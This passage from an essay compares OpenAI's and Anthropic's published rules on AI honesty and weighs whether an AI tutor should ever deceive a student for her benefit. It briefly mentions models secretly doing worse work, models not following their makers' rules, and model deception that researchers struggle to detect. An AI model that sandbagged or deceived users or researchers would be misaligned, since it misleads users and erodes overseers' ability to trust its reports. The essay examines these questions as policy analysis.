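OpenAI replaced that version on 29 October 2026 with one reorganised around five values, including honesty and human agency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in substance. Users can still explicitly override rules at the "user" level, which in 2025 included OpenAI's rule against lying.

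This difference could matter to the man with the health app. If the app's developer told Claude to exaggerate his risk, Anthropic's rules would require Claude to refuse, because developers may not have it deceive users with false information or endanger their health. Under OpenAI's 2025 rule, an explicit instruction could override the default against lying. OpenAI relied partly on policing developers afterwards, and warned them that they might break its usage policies and lose their accounts if they misled people. Its rules against causing harm might still have stopped the model from exaggerating the man's risk.

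The two companies are closer on declining to help. Askell and colleagues let Claude refuse all or part of a task without giving a reason, as long as it makes clear that it isn't helping. In an example from OpenAI's 2025 rules, a model has confidential instructions never to use the word "delve". If a user asks whether its instructions mention the word, the model should decline to answer rather than say "no". OpenAI allowed a lie only as a last resort, for instance when even a refusal would reveal something confidential. Secretly doing worse work conflicts with both companies' rules, but OpenAI's finding shows that a model may not follow its maker's published rules.

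Both companies also warn their models against paternalism. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs. The model can ask whether a user will regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as a decision they have made.

### What a ban on deception would cost

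A rule against all deception will sometimes stop an AI system from helping someone. For example, a student might freeze whenever she thinks a question is hard. Her tutor has tried encouragement, easier questions and more time. One day he says, "Here's another easy one," and gives her the hardest question from last year's final exam. She solves it, and he tells her where it came from.

The tutor's lie lasted ten minutes and corrected a false belief that had held the student back for years. It resembles a therapist giving a patient one false force reading and then immediately revealing the deception. If nothing else worked, an AI tutor that never deceives could not help her.

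Many people would admire the human tutor. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, welcomes strict codes of honesty but accepts that many good people tell white lies more freely. Askell and colleagues prefer good judgement to strict rules in most matters, because following rules rigidly can do harm in cases the rules weren't written for. They therefore need a special reason to make honesty nearly absolute.

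Part of their reason is scale. A human tutor may have known the student for a year, while an AI tutor has only a few lines of text and applies the same policy to everyone who seems similar. Some of those students would fail the "easy" question and conclude that they were hopeless. Askell and colleagues suggest imagining 1,000 people who send the same message, then choosing the best single response to all of them.

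Deceiving more students multiplies the benefits as well as the harms, so scale alone doesn't decide whether the lie is justified. If the lie helped nine students for each one it hurt, using it on a million students would help 900,000 and hurt 100,000. The stronger objection is that the lie undermines trust. Once students know that the tutor sometimes calls hard questions easy, they learn nothing from hearing that a question is easy, even when it is. Students who never needed the lie also lose information they could rely on.

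Motives are also hard to check. Colleagues can question a therapist who misleads a patient, and a professional body can discipline her. A company that earns money when people keep using its coach could claim that almost any profitable lie was for the user's own good. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company to optimising its model's responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue. But an outsider who sees only a false statement can't tell whether it was meant to help the user or to raise revenue.

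Researchers face a similar problem with the model itself. If a model is allowed to deceive people for good reasons, researchers who catch it deceiving someone have to work out whether its reason was good, and its explanation may be part of the deception. A rule against deceiving anyone without their agreement lets researchers treat every such case as a fault. This is probably the best argument for the rule, since it applies even when a particular lie would have done no harm. The argument is weaker against a therapist with one robot and one patient, because she can see the true figures and is accountable for how she uses them.

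Users can also regain some of the benefit they lose under the rule. Askell and colleagues don't consider it dishonest for Claude to tell a lie that the user has asked for, so the student could give her AI tutor permission to mislead her about difficulty. The tutor could also mix hard and easy questions without labelling them, then show her afterwards which ones she had solved. Nobody seems to have compared this method with telling her that a hard question is easy. Students still lose out if only a lie would help them and they would never think to ask for one, but there is no good estimate of how many such students there are.
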